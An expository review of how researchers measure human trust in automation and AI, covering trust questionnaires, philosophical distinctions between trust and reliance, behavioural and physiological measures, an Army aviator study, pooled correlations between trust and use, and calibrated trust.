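A pilot who fills in the Jian scale has to rate how deceptive and underhanded the autopilot is and how much integrity it has. Suppose the pilot thinks an autopilot has no intentions. Then it can't set out to deceive anyone, so 1 ("not at all") seems the right answer to the first two items. But it can't have integrity either, so that item also gets a 1.

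If the pilot answers 4 to the other nine items, the averages are 2.8 for distrust and about 3.6 for trust. Both are below the midpoint because three of the answers reflect the pilot's view of autopilots in general, not of this one. People who hold that view will tend to score lower on both trust and distrust, which makes the two look less like opposites.

### How people answer when an item does not seem to apply

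Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, let people say when an item made no sense. Their 78 participants read a story in which a robot led them to a meeting room, with a detour into the wrong room. When a fire broke out, the robot beckoned them away from a glowing exit sign. Each participant then completed one questionnaire and could mark any item as not applicable to this robot or to robots in general.

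On average, participants marked 34.3% of the items about sincerity and ethics as not applicable to robots in general, compared with 6.7% of the items about capability and reliability. Nearly half marked "principled" as not applicable. Nobody marked any item that way in Schaefer's scale, or in a scale about the participants' own intentions, such as whether they wished they could monitor the robot's decisions.

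Participants also explained their answers to the items on sincerity and ethics:

| Explanation | Usual rating, if they gave one |
|---|---|
| Only humans have this quality | Neutral or low |
| Robots have no feelings | Low |
| Robots can't lie or mean harm | High |
| The robot can't be the opposite, for instance disingenuous | Often very high |
| The robot reflects whoever programmed it | Varied |
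| The story doesn't give enough information | Midpoint |

Two people who agree that a robot has no inner life may give it opposite ratings. Someone could rate its honesty highly because they think it would choose not to lie or because they think it is unable to. Only 21 people rated these items, so the study shows that people interpret them in different ways but not how common each interpretation is.

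In a second study, some people read the fire story and others read about a humanlike robot that promised not to immobilise them in a computer game, broke the promise and apologised. Readers of the fire story marked 19.4% of the sincerity and ethics items as not applicable to robots in general, compared with 4.0% for readers of the game story. People's views about what robots can be are apparently not fixed, and people are more willing to judge a robot morally when it makes promises.

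Other participants had to rate every item. Their average scores did not differ significantly from those of people who could opt out, but with only 30 to 35 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a half-point difference. Items that many people had marked as not applicable also got more "neither disagree nor agree" answers, so people may choose the midpoint because they have no answer rather than because they trust the robot moderately.

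### Trusting someone and relying on something

Philosophers have long debated whether "trust" is the right word for attitudes to objects. Many distinguish trust from mere reliance, by which they mean counting on something to behave as expected. Human factors researchers use "reliance" more narrowly, to refer only to behaviour.

*Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) distinguishes trust from reliance by how people may react when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. For Baier, trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, which makes betrayal possible. Shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the shelves may keep buying food there because they count on security guards to deter poisoners, in which case they still rely on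 other people but no longer trust them.

Goodwill may be too strict a condition for trust. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* cites Onora O'Neill's example of a patient who trusts a doctor's professionalism without expecting goodwill. Katherine Hawley based trust on commitment instead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates this with Hawley's example of someone who counts on a companion to bring lunch. This is only reliance if the companion has made no commitment, but if the two planned to eat together, the person can reasonably feel betrayed when no lunch arrives.

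On Hawley's account, distrust also requires a commitment. To distrust someone is to believe they have a commitment but not rely on them to meet it, according to the University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment*. A patient should not distrust a doctor for refusing opioids the doctor never had a commitment to provide. If an autopilot can't make commitments, neither trust nor distrust in it is appropriate. The pilot who answered 1 to the items on both deception and integrity in effect agreed with Hawley.

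Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that an AI system can't betray people, because it doesn't act out of goodwill and can't bear responsibility for what it does. People can still be confident in the system, think it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. If a lift is out of order, its users can be disappointed but not betrayed. Ryan also gives the example of women whose sexist employer treats them well only because he fears legal sanctions. He isn't trustworthy, even though they can predict his behaviour.

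Some theories treat trust as only a prediction about what another party will do, which Ryan considers reliance. Lee and See's definition requires neither goodwill nor commitment, so Ryan would probably count much of what human factors researchers measure as reliance. Researchers would still need to measure the pilot's attitude even if they called it reliance. Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy may shift responsibility away from the companies that make and use it.

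*Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from what people expect of an informant. Pupils can rely on the lessons of a science teacher who teaches evolution accurately but secretly doesn't believe it, but Pritchard thinks they would feel betrayed if they found out. He argues that a trustworthy informant must believe what they say, and that generative AI can't do this because it doesn't understand its own output. On this view, such a system can be wrong, as a thermometer can, but it can't lie. The argument depends on the claim that these systems lack understanding, which Pritchard acknowledges some researchers dispute. Ryan's argument also depends on an assumption, that AI can't consciously feel anything, and it covers only systems built for limited tasks.

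### Trust in a function, or in the people behind it

Even if no machine deserves this richer kind of trust, people may still give it. Mark Coeckelbergh argues that people can have "quasi trust" in machines that appear to them as social partners. Ryan replies that such trust is misplaced. But misplaced trust is still an attitude that can affect what people do, so researchers need questionnaires that can detect it. Pritchard accepts that people often trust generative AI much as they trust a person, although he thinks they are mistaken. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn’t*, also argues that people really do trust inanimate objects.

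Nguyen describes a kind of trust that suits objects. A climber trusts a rope when they rely on it without stopping to ask whether it will hold. A runner crossing a muddy field has to rely on the ground, but tests each step and so doesn't trust it. Nguyen argues that this trust makes an object part of a person's own activity, which is why people may feel betrayed when a rope fails, as they do when their memory fails. Feeling betrayed doesn't mean the rope has done anything morally wrong.

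A pilot who no longer thinks about whether the autopilot will hold its course trusts it in Nguyen's sense, and can report this without attributing a mind to the autopilot. The item "The system has integrity" is a poor measure of this kind of trust. An item about how often the pilot feels the need to check the autopilot would be a better one.

People who seem to trust a machine may instead trust its makers. Sanford Goldberg suggests that when a phone fails, the owner feels betrayed by the company. Ryan makes a similar point about the auction site eBay, whose users rely on its software but can trust the company to deal with fraud. Nguyen objects that people can trust one without trusting the other. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope cares about what has happened to that rope, not just whether its maker had good intentions. Makers may also not understand how their machine-learning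 systems work, so trust in the makers can't fully replace trust in the system.

A pilot could trust an autopilot's makers but not the autopilot, or the reverse. The questionnaire item "The system is deceptive" doesn't distinguish between distrust of the makers and distrust of the machine. A respondent may agree with it because the display is misleading, because the maker concealed a fault, or because they think the machine means to mislead them.

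### The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust

Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman designed a questionnaire that keeps moral questions but lets people decline to answer them. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes it as a measure of perceived trustworthiness. Malle and Ullman began with 62 words and phrases and asked people whether each was closer to trusting an agent to complete a task or to trusting it not to put them at risk. They expected two groups but found four: capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. In a second study, people sorted 32 words into bins for these four qualities, with a fifth for words that fitted none. Between 51% and 88% of people agreed on where the top words in each bin belonged.

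The first version has 16 items, such as "competent", "consistent", "principled" and "candid". People rate an agent on each item from 0 to 7 or choose "Does Not Fit". In *MDMT*, the instructions for the scale, Ullman and Malle (2019) average the capable and reliable items into a score for capacity trust, later called performance trust, and the ethical and sincere items into a score for moral trust. They treat "Does Not Fit" as a missing answer.

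Whether a person answers "Does Not Fit" or 0 can greatly change their score. Suppose someone rates a robot 6 on two of the eight moral items and thinks the other six can't apply to robots. If they choose "Does Not Fit" for those six, their moral trust score is 6. If they answer 0 instead, it is 1.5. Researchers should therefore report how often people chose "Does Not Fit" as well as the average score.

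Malle and Ullman later added benevolence. They had 92 people sort 41 words into two to six groups, choosing the number and names of the groups themselves. Most (74%) made at least four groups, and the most common names were "competent", "moral", "honest", "dependable" and "caring". The second version has 20 items, four for each of these five qualities. The developers reported much of this work in Ullman's dissertation, *Developing a Multi-Dimensional Model and Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2021), which helps explain why the paper on the second version has such a low rating in the HRI Scale Database.

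Sorting words has the same weakness here as it had in developing the Jian scale. People may know that "kind" and "candid" mean different things and still give a robot similar ratings on both, as Malle and Ullman acknowledge. When people rate actual agents, scores for the different qualities often correlate above 0.5, and analyses typically yield only two factors.

*Mortal vs. Machine*, a questionnaire for comparing people with robots, leaves out benevolence on the grounds that current robots can't show real goodwill and that many people don't answer the existing items about it. It asks instead about ability and about whether the person or robot weighs priorities as the respondent would. These questions are easier to apply to a machine, but they can't show whether people believe that a robot cares about them.

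### Do people separate performance from morality?

Ullman and Malle's *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* reports an experiment in which 759 people rated a fictional robot before and after its behaviour changed. In one story, a robot at an airport chose suspicious travellers for body searches. At first it completed the task 7 times out of 10, and a month later it did so either 10 times or 4 times out of 10. Other versions changed whether the robot followed the airport's procedures, needed prompting or gave its real reasons.

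Ratings of reliability and capability moved together, as did ratings of ethics and sincerity. If people saw the four qualities as separate, news about reliability should have mainly changed the reliability ratings. The two pairs also overlapped, since whether the robot followed the rules explained between 13% and 23% of the variation in each of the four scores. A robot that ignores procedures may be less dependable, so this overlap could reflect sensible reasoning as well as a general good or bad impression. Changing the robot's capability and sincerity had little effect on any of the scores, which weakened the test.

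Malle and Ullman report better results from the final study in Ullman's dissertation, in which news about an agent's kindness affected the benevolence score more than the other scores. A laboratory experiment in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) also suggests that moral trust and performance trust can change separately. After a small humanoid robot violated people's trust, moral trust fell significantly (p = 0.003), while the change in performance trust wasn't significant (p = 0.07). But only 14 participants provided usable data, and the difference in significance doesn't show that the two changes themselves differed.

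Choung and colleagues found a similar division in attitudes to AI. They wrote items on competence, benevolence and integrity, the three qualities in Mayer and colleagues' model. In their factor analysis, the benevolence and integrity items formed a single factor, which they called human-like trust, and the competence items formed a separate one, which they called functionality trust.

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, retested this 11-item scale on 403 American adults. Each participant read a description of a new chatbot from an American or a Chinese developer and rated it before talking to it. Models with two and three factors fitted almost equally well (CFI of 0.955 and 0.957). In the three-factor model, benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.97, so Liu and colleagues merged them. They then allowed for the similar wording of two benevolence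 items, which raised the CFI to 0.978. They compared the two-factor model only with the three-factor model, so these figures don't show that two factors fit better than one.

The national labels provide better evidence. People reported less human-like trust in the "Chinese" chatbot (by 0.26 standard deviations) but practically the same functionality trust. A single general impression would have affected both scores. However, participants had not yet used the chatbot, and the two descriptions differed only in its name and nationality. The human-like score may therefore reflect what people thought of the company or country behind the chatbot, as Goldberg's account suggests.

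All participants then debated the same model, GPT-4o, which argued against their initial view. On a 100-point scale, their average position moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's, and the label made no detectable difference to this shift. So in this case, lower human-like trust did not protect people from persuasion.

### Does humanlike wording raise trust?

Words like "honest" and "sincere" might lead people to think of a machine as a person. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues warn that a questionnaire measuring whether people see a robot as truthful could suggest to them that robots can be truthful. Critics of AI marketing have a similar worry about claims that products "know" or "decide" things.

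In *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of humanlike descriptions on 954 people. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two legal advisers or two health apps, and wrote a humanlike and a plain description of each product. For each pair, participants chose between one product described in humanlike terms and the other described in plain terms. Some chose the product they would trust more for their own use, some chose the one likely to give users better output, and some answered both questions.

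People choosing a product for personal use picked the one with the humanlike description 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51%. This isn't significantly different from an even split, and with so many choices, a large overall effect is unlikely. People did tend to prefer humanlike descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants. They preferred plain descriptions of drones in the first of the two studies, but not in the second, which used a different kind of humanlike language. People aged 61 to 65 clearly preferred humanlike descriptions, but the overall association with age was only just significant, and the researchers also tested several other characteristics.

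These choices don't show how much people trusted either product. Some participants wrote that they distrusted both and had picked the less risky one. Someone who chose a humanlike description may have expected better performance rather than more honesty. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large general effect of wording on choice, but it can't show whether humanlike wording or moral items in a questionnaire raise moral trust in particular.

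### What a moral-trust score can show

A change in moral-trust scores can show that people see a machine differently after it breaks a rule, or when they learn who made it. Researchers can use this result without deciding whether the machine is a moral agent. But a high score doesn't show that the machine is honest, or even that the respondent thinks it is capable of honesty. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues recommend letting people say that an item doesn't apply to this robot, that it doesn't apply to any robot, or that they don't have enough information. These answers would help researchers interpret the remaining ratings.

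A robot's moral-trust score is hard to compare with a person's. If people rate a colleague as sincere because she chooses to tell the truth, and a robot as sincere because it can't lie, the same score represents two different judgements.

Researchers also have difficulty telling whether moral trust in a machine is too high. They can check people's estimates of a robot's errors against its record, but no record shows whether a score of 6 for sincerity is correct. They can get closer by asking about conduct. The paid rankings of McGrath and colleagues' phone-plan assistant could mislead users whether or not the assistant had any intentions. Researchers could ask users how likely payments are to affect the ranking, then compare the answers with how the assistant ranks the plans. They could separately ask whether users expect the company to disclose those payments.

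## Do people who report more trust rely on the machine more?

If scores on the Jian scale predict behaviour, pilots who score high should leave the autopilot on more than pilots who score low. To check this, researchers have to record how people use a machine as well as their trust scores.

### Recording behaviour

Suppose an autopilot can prompt pilots to switch it on, and pilots can also switch it on unprompted. Researchers can log several things without asking the pilots anything, but each has at least one explanation other than trust:

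| Measure | What researchers record | Another reason for the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Whether the pilot acts on a prompt, alarm or recommendation | The pilot is too busy to check it |
| Delegation | Whether the pilot hands over a task unprompted | The task is tedious to do by hand |
| Time engaged | The share of the flight with the autopilot on | Taking over would be too much effort |
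| Overrides | How often the pilot takes back control | The pilot wants to practise flying |
| Switching | How often the pilot drops their own answer for the machine's | The pilot was only guessing |
| Weight of advice | How far the pilot moves an estimate towards the machine's | The pilot always splits the difference |

Switching to the machine's answer shows reliance only when the person first disagreed with it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore has people decide before they see the AI's prediction, and counts how often they accept the prediction when it differs from their decision.

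Weight of advice records smaller changes of mind. If $A$ is a person's first estimate, $R$ the machine's recommendation and $B$ the person's second estimate, then

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{B-A}{R-A}$$

If a pilot thinks there is enough fuel for 60 minutes, sees the computer's estimate of 40 and settles on 54, the pilot's weight of advice is $(54-60)/(40-60)=0.3$. It would be 0 if the pilot ignored the computer and 1 if the pilot adopted its estimate.

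*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports that people in studies of advice typically move, on average, about 30% of the way from their first estimate to the advice. But someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30% would have the same average without ever compromising. In the paper's experiment, 89 people estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a display, saw a machine's recommendation and estimated again. Most people's answers fitted simple averaging, however far the recommendation was from their first estimate. Love and colleagues treat the size of the shift as a measure of trust, but it could also be a habit, since averaging two estimates is often sensible even for someone with no particular opinion of the machine.

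People may also use a machine because they don't yet trust it. Lee and See note that operators sometimes accept worse performance for a while to find out how the automation behaves. A log would record this as reliance. In Mayer and colleagues' model, risk-taking comes after trust and also depends on the situation. Kohn and colleagues place behavioural measures at this risk-taking step.

### Eyes, skin and brain

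Researchers want to measure the attitude itself without interrupting the task. They could track where people look, because a pilot who trusts the autopilot has less reason to watch it. In the last of his four experiments, Lee found that operators of the simulated pasteurisation plant more often checked the controllers they distrusted. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar result from de Visser and colleagues' study of automated parking, in which people spent more time watching a system they trusted less.

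In a doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) averaged the correlations between trust and watching the automation and got -0.31. Patton suggests watching may be the best behavioural measure of trust. But the average comes from only three correlations, two from a study of 35 people and the third, the strongest, from six people. Weighting them by the number of people weakens the average to -0.27.

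Workload also affects where people look. Patton describes an experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues in which people trusted the automation less as their workload rose, but also looked at the automated task less, perhaps because they were too busy. Someone who took less looking as a sign of more trust would have concluded that their trust had risen.

Skin conductance rises when people sweat, and this can happen before they recognise a danger. Lee and See describe a gambling experiment in which it rose before risky choices, even when players could not yet identify them as risky. But it shows only that a person is aroused, and a pilot might be sweating because of a storm, a difficult landing or an argument with the co-pilot. For this reason, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, left physiological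 measures out of their analysis of trust, arguing that they fit stress better. Heart rate has the same problem. Stites and colleagues cite a study of a self-driving golf cart in which heart measurements, questionnaires and behaviour showed little agreement.

Brain recordings can be tied more closely to particular events, because electrodes on the scalp pick up the brain's response in the first second or so after a machine makes a mistake. Stites and colleagues had people watch a simulated machine-learning model identify the middle letter in rows such as HHSHH. The model was right either 60% or 90% of the time. A later part of the brain's response to errors, called the late positive component, was larger for the 90% model.

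This could be a sign of trust, because an error is more surprising from a machine that people expect to be right, but it could also be surprise at any rare event. The link with trust ratings was also inconsistent. In one condition, where the model was 60% reliable and its errors followed a bias, people who reported more trust had a smaller response. A previous experiment by de Visser and colleagues had found that more trust went with a larger response, though in an earlier part of the signal. Stites and colleagues found that this part did not vary with the model's reliability, although it had in de Visser's experiment. They also acknowledge that no known brain response is specific to trust in automation. Their participants only watched the model and made no decisions with it, so the results can't show whether the brain response predicts reliance.

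### The Army aviator study

Ranes and colleagues tested whether trust scores predict behaviour in 17 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four computer-simulated trials of about five minutes, monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources at the same time. The aviators could switch on automation for any task, either on their own initiative, which counted as delegation, or in response to a prompt when their performance dropped, which counted as compliance.

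The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. Before the trials, the aviators filled in a six-item questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation. After each trial, they completed the Jian scale. They also rated their workload during the trials.

Aviators with more general trust gave the automation higher Jian scores (p = 0.047), but neither measure predicted what they did:

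| Behaviour | General trust | Jian score | What did predict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | p = 0.74 | p = 0.99 | The type of task |
| Compliance | p = 0.72 | p = 0.39 | Workload |
| Time engaged | p > 0.48 | p > 0.48 | Delegation, and less strongly compliance |

Whether aviators delegated a task depended heavily on its type. They delegated resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. They performed better when they used the automation more, scoring about one point higher for each additional 10% of the time it was on, but they didn't report a lower workload.

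Ranes and colleagues conclude that aviators' control over the automation matters, because delegation led to longer use than compliance did. But the prompts appeared only after performance had dropped, so an aviator who waited for one might have had less time to use the automation. The difference may therefore come partly from the timing of the prompts.

The automation's reliability did not significantly affect how much the aviators used it. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both 70% and 90% reliability good enough. The aviators may also have had trouble telling the two levels apart. The experimenters lowered reliability by changing how quickly the automation responded and how closely it kept to its targets, which is harder to notice in five minutes than an outright failure.

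### What a study of 17 people can show

Ranes and colleagues describe their results as a gap between belief and behaviour. But a result that isn't significant doesn't show that two things are unrelated, especially with so few people. The uncertainty in a correlation $r$ is easiest to calculate after converting it to

$$z=\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ people. If the observed correlation is exactly zero, $z$ is also zero, and with 17 people its 95% interval is

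$$0\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{14}}\approx\pm0.52$$

Converted back, this gives correlations from -0.48 to 0.48. So even if trust and use had been uncorrelated among these 17 aviators, the true correlation among aviators in general could be nearly 0.5, which would be substantial for two things measured so differently.

A correlation also has to reach about 0.48 to be significant with 17 people. The link between general trust and Jian scores corresponds to roughly 0.49, so it was only just significant. If the true correlation between trust and use were 0.15, a study of this size would have about a 9% chance of finding a significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take around 350 people.

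The study had somewhat more information about the Jian scores, because each aviator completed the scale four times. The researchers could see whether an aviator used the automation more when their trust rose from one trial to the next. This comparison is less useful if each aviator's trust changed little, and Ranes and colleagues don't report whether Jian scores were higher at 90% than at 70%. If the aviators barely noticed the difference, their scores would probably have changed little.

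The Jian scores also measured trust in the automation as a whole, but how often the aviators delegated depended heavily on the task. They delegated resource management 87% of the time and communications 37% of the time. A single score could not predict that difference. Ratings for each task might have predicted it better, because an aviator could trust the automation to manage fuel but not to answer the radio.

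### Pooled results

Larger studies have found a link, though often a weak one. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people made a decision, discussed it with a conversational AI and decided again. Those who considered the AI more competent were more likely to follow it, controlling for their initial position (standardised coefficient 0.21, p = 0.04). None of the other kinds of trust measured had a significant positive effect.

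*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* found that people with favourable beliefs about a face-matching aid gained more accuracy from using it. But participants in the first experiment reported these beliefs only at the end, so they may have thought well of the aid because it had helped them.

Patton pooled 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and their compliance, reliance or use of automation. They ranged from -0.23 to 0.71, and eight were negative. Patton reports an average of 0.15 in the results and 0.13 in the discussion. Recalculating it from the listed correlations, weighted by sample size, gives about 0.16. A correlation of 0.15 means that differences in trust ratings account for only about 2% of the variation in behaviour.

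The highest correlation, 0.71, came from an experiment by Muir and Moray with six people. Its 95% interval runs from about -0.24 to 0.97, which includes both a weak negative correlation and a nearly perfect positive one. Half of the weight in the average comes from one study by Chien and colleagues, which contributed five correlations and probably counted some people twice. Leaving out that study lowers the average to 0.10. The true average could be somewhat different, but these data give little reason to think it is large.

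Patton and Wickens (2024) also conclude in their published review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, that people who trust automation more don't necessarily depend on it more. In a separate analysis of experiments that changed the machine's reliability, they found that higher reliability increased both trust and dependence, but trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence.

People can also change how much they depend on a machine without reporting a change in trust. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, one group's automation became more reliable during the experiment and the other's became less reliable. People's dependence on it changed accordingly, but their trust ratings did not. An earlier experiment had found that trust did change. The researchers suggest that the results may differ because people answered before they saw the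 advice, which could have made them compare it with their own performance.

These correlations with behaviour are weak compared with the partial correlation of 0.63 that Razin and Feigh found between general trust and people's intention to use a system. Asking about both in the same questionnaire may have raised that figure, and a scale that predicts intentions well may still predict behaviour poorly.

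### Comparing people and following one person

The pooled correlations are about whether more trusting people use automation more than less trusting people do. They can't tell us whether one person uses it more when their own trust rises. Suppose two pilots fly with the same autopilot before and after an upgrade:

| | Trust before | Time engaged before | Trust after | Time engaged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
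| Pilot A | 3 | 70% | 5 | 90% |
| Pilot B | 5 | 30% | 7 | 50% |

Pilot A and Pilot B each use the autopilot more when they trust it more. But B always trusts it more than A does and uses it less, perhaps because B enjoys flying by hand. A researcher who surveyed both pilots only once would conclude that trust reduces use.

Something similar may explain an odd result from the simulated pasteurisation plant. Patton lists three correlations from an experiment by Lee and Moray with 18 operators, and all three are slightly negative. Yet when Lee followed operators over many trials, a model based on their trust, self-confidence and individual biases explained most of the variation in their use of the automatic controllers. Lee's third experiment also found that these biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation. General attitudes may therefore affect reliance, although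 the aviator study found no sign of this and *Adjust for Trust* cites earlier work in which people's propensity to trust did not predict their reliance on AI.

### Trust minus self-confidence

Lee and Moray found that operators tended to leave a job to the automatic controller when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, describe how Gao and Lee later turned this into a model:

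$$P=T-SC$$

Here $T$ is trust in the machine, $SC$ is confidence in doing the job by hand, and $P$ is the preference for using the machine. A pilot with a trust of 6 and a self-confidence of 4 has the same preference as one with a trust of 3 and a self-confidence of 1. Both leave the autopilot on, but the first thinks it's very good, while the second thinks it's poor but still better than their own flying. If the second pilot became more skilled, they might start flying by hand even though their trust in the autopilot hadn't changed.

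Patton tested this idea on about 150 students who ran a simulated warehouse. The students matched barcodes while dispatching trucks as they filled up, and twice chose whether to have an automated alert for the trucks. Those who never chose the alert trusted it less than the others did, but those who chose it once trusted it about as much as those who chose it both times. Self-confidence differed across all three groups, with the most confident students using the alert least. The gap between self-confidence and trust also differed across the three groups.

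However, the students rated their trust and self-confidence after making each choice and working with or without the alert. Students who had just used the alert had more recent experience of it, and some may have adjusted their ratings to match what they had done. The experiment therefore can't show that the attitudes caused the choices.

The students' confidence did not match their performance very well. When the barcodes were harder to tell apart, they dispatched fewer trucks on time (57% instead of 63%), but they were not significantly less confident and did not use the alert significantly more.

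In Patton's second experiment, 50 people tried to spot a hostile ship among others on a screen. Use of an automated aid correlated with trust at 0.25 and with trust minus self-confidence at 0.27. Neither correlation was significant, and subtracting self-confidence hardly improved the prediction. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) also compared trust with self-confidence, using an alarm system, in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. Patton notes that people who trusted the alarm system less than they trusted themselves still did not do the whole task by hand.

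Differences in self-confidence can weaken the link between trust and use, but probably not enough to explain the pooled results. Suppose use depends only on $T-SC$, and trust and self-confidence vary by the same amount between people. If they correlate at $\rho$, the correlation between trust and use is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

If trust and self-confidence vary equally and are unrelated, the correlation between trust and the difference between the two is 0.71. If they correlate at 0.5, because some people are optimistic about everything, it is 0.5. It falls to 0.15 only if they correlate at about 0.96. It could also fall that low if self-confidence varied much more than trust, but if the two were unrelated, the standard deviation of self-confidence would have to be more than six times that of trust. Other influences on behaviour, or errors in measuring it, must account for much of the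 gap between 0.15 and the higher values expected.

### When trust matters more, and when it matters less

Hoff and Bashir, cited by Patton, suggest that trust has less influence on what people do when they have less freedom to decide, or when they can't tell how much the machine is helping them. In Patton's ship experiment, people identified the target correctly 26% of the time alone and 43% with the aid. But those who gained most from the aid were not significantly more likely to use it when they had the choice. Participants learned after each trial whether their own answer was right, but not whether the aid had been right, so its benefit may have been hard to see.

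A heavy workload can leave people little choice about whether to rely on a machine. *Understanding Is Key* describes operators at the simulated pasteurisation plant who used automation despite its low reliability, because they could not manage faults by hand. *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that when a task gets harder, people may depend on the machine more because they feel less able to do the task themselves, or less because they see the machine make more mistakes. If both happen, trust falls while use stays the same or even rises.

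The experiments on workload disagree about how strong this effect is. In Chien and colleagues' experiment, trust and compliance were both higher under a heavy workload, while people were more willing to accept the absence of an alarm under a light one. Patton's third experiment changed how difficult the task seemed without changing its actual difficulty, and perceived workload influenced how much people used the automation.

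Convenience can also lead people to rely on a machine they distrust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted AI's competence, citing its false statements, shallow reasoning and poor mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. They considered human experts competent but relied on them less, partly because of the social barriers to asking for help. A student can reasonably ask a chatbot they distrust if the alternative is an awkward visit to a professor. Interviews like these can explain why trust and reliance differ, but they don't measure how often this happens.

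Trust should matter more when people have a choice but can't easily tell whether the machine is right. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite work on combat systems in which the link between trust and reliance was stronger for more complex systems and in new situations. This fits Lee and See's view that trust guides reliance when the automation is too complex to understand completely. For example, a pilot who has just started using an autopilot has to depend more on a general impression of it than a pilot who knows exactly when it fails.

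### Faulty scales, or separate things?

Perhaps trust strongly affects reliance but the questionnaires measure trust badly. The Jian scale gives some reason to suspect this, because its combined score mixes trust with distrust and its items don't specify a task. People may also be poor at judging their own attitudes.

Random error in the answers can't explain much of the gap, though. If the Jian scale has an internal consistency of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.5 would shrink to 0.15 only if the measure of behaviour had a consistency of about 0.1, which would make it almost entirely random error. This is possible when researchers record a single choice, but less likely when they record how long people use automation over several trials.

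A consistent scale could still measure something other than trust, such as how much people like the machine. In many experiments, trust scores fall when the machine performs worse, but that test is too weak to rule out this possibility.

The other explanation is that the scales work reasonably well but trust and reliance are different things, as Lee and See's distinction between attitude and behaviour implies. Love and colleagues point out a similar gap in psychology, where questionnaires about self-control often disagree with tests of it. If this explanation is right, even a perfect measure of trust would predict behaviour poorly when people are overloaded or have no good alternative.

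Ranes and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop measures of trust that capture behaviour instead of belief. That makes sense for predicting how much aviators will use a system, but if trust is an attitude, recording behaviour doesn't measure it any better. As Stites and colleagues point out, two people can both decide to rely on a machine while holding quite different views of how trustworthy it is.

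An experiment could help separate the two explanations. For each task, pilots would rate their trust in an autopilot and in themselves on several scales, then choose whether to delegate the task. The researchers would randomly vary the workload and the effort needed to switch the autopilot on. If the existing scales are faulty, a scale that names the task should predict delegation much better than the Jian scale under the same conditions. If outside pressures explain the gap, every scale should predict delegation better when the workload is light and the autopilot is easy to switch on. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment could show how much each contributes.

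Trust can also matter when it doesn't change whether people use a machine. Patton gives the example of an operator who distrusts a system but has too much work to manage without it. That operator may keep checking the system, which adds stress and takes attention away from other tasks, but a log of how long the system was on would look the same as a confident operator's. Lee and See describe a similar problem among drivers whose workload rose because they trusted neither an automated hazard warning nor themselves.

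## What is calibrated trust, and how can it be measured?

To find out whether a pilot trusts an autopilot too much, researchers have to compare the pilot's trust with how well the autopilot works. Two pilots may trust it equally, one in clear weather, where it rarely fails, and the other in fog, where it often does. Researchers can't tell from a log of how long the autopilot was on whether either pilot was right to leave it on.

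### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration, one of three properties of trust that Lee and See describe, is the match between how much a person trusts a machine and what the machine can do. On a graph with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal and overtrust lies above it. Lee and See call trust below the diagonal "distrust", but "undertrust" is clearer because distrust may be a separate attitude.

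Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose an autopilot holds its course on 99% of calm approaches and 70% of gusty ones. A pilot who trusts it almost equally on both has poor resolution. Lee and See cite studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with the machine's capability and other people's changed relatively little.

Specificity is how much trust depends on the particular part of the machine or the particular moment. A pilot with high functional specificity might trust the autopilot to hold altitude but not to land. With high temporal specificity, the pilot's trust would fall when fog came in and recover when it cleared. A pilot with low temporal specificity would adjust their trust only in response to long-term changes.

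Trust can be calibrated on average and still be too high or too low nearly all the time. For example, a pilot who trusts the autopilot moderately in all weather may trust it too little on calm days and too much on gusty ones.

### Trust for the right reasons

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, add a condition about what causes trust. They call trust warranted if the machine's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted if something else does. Their example is an AI model with a polished interface. A developer with a large budget can afford both a good interface and a good model, so the two often go together. But a user who trusts the model because of its interface would trust it just as much if its predictions got worse.

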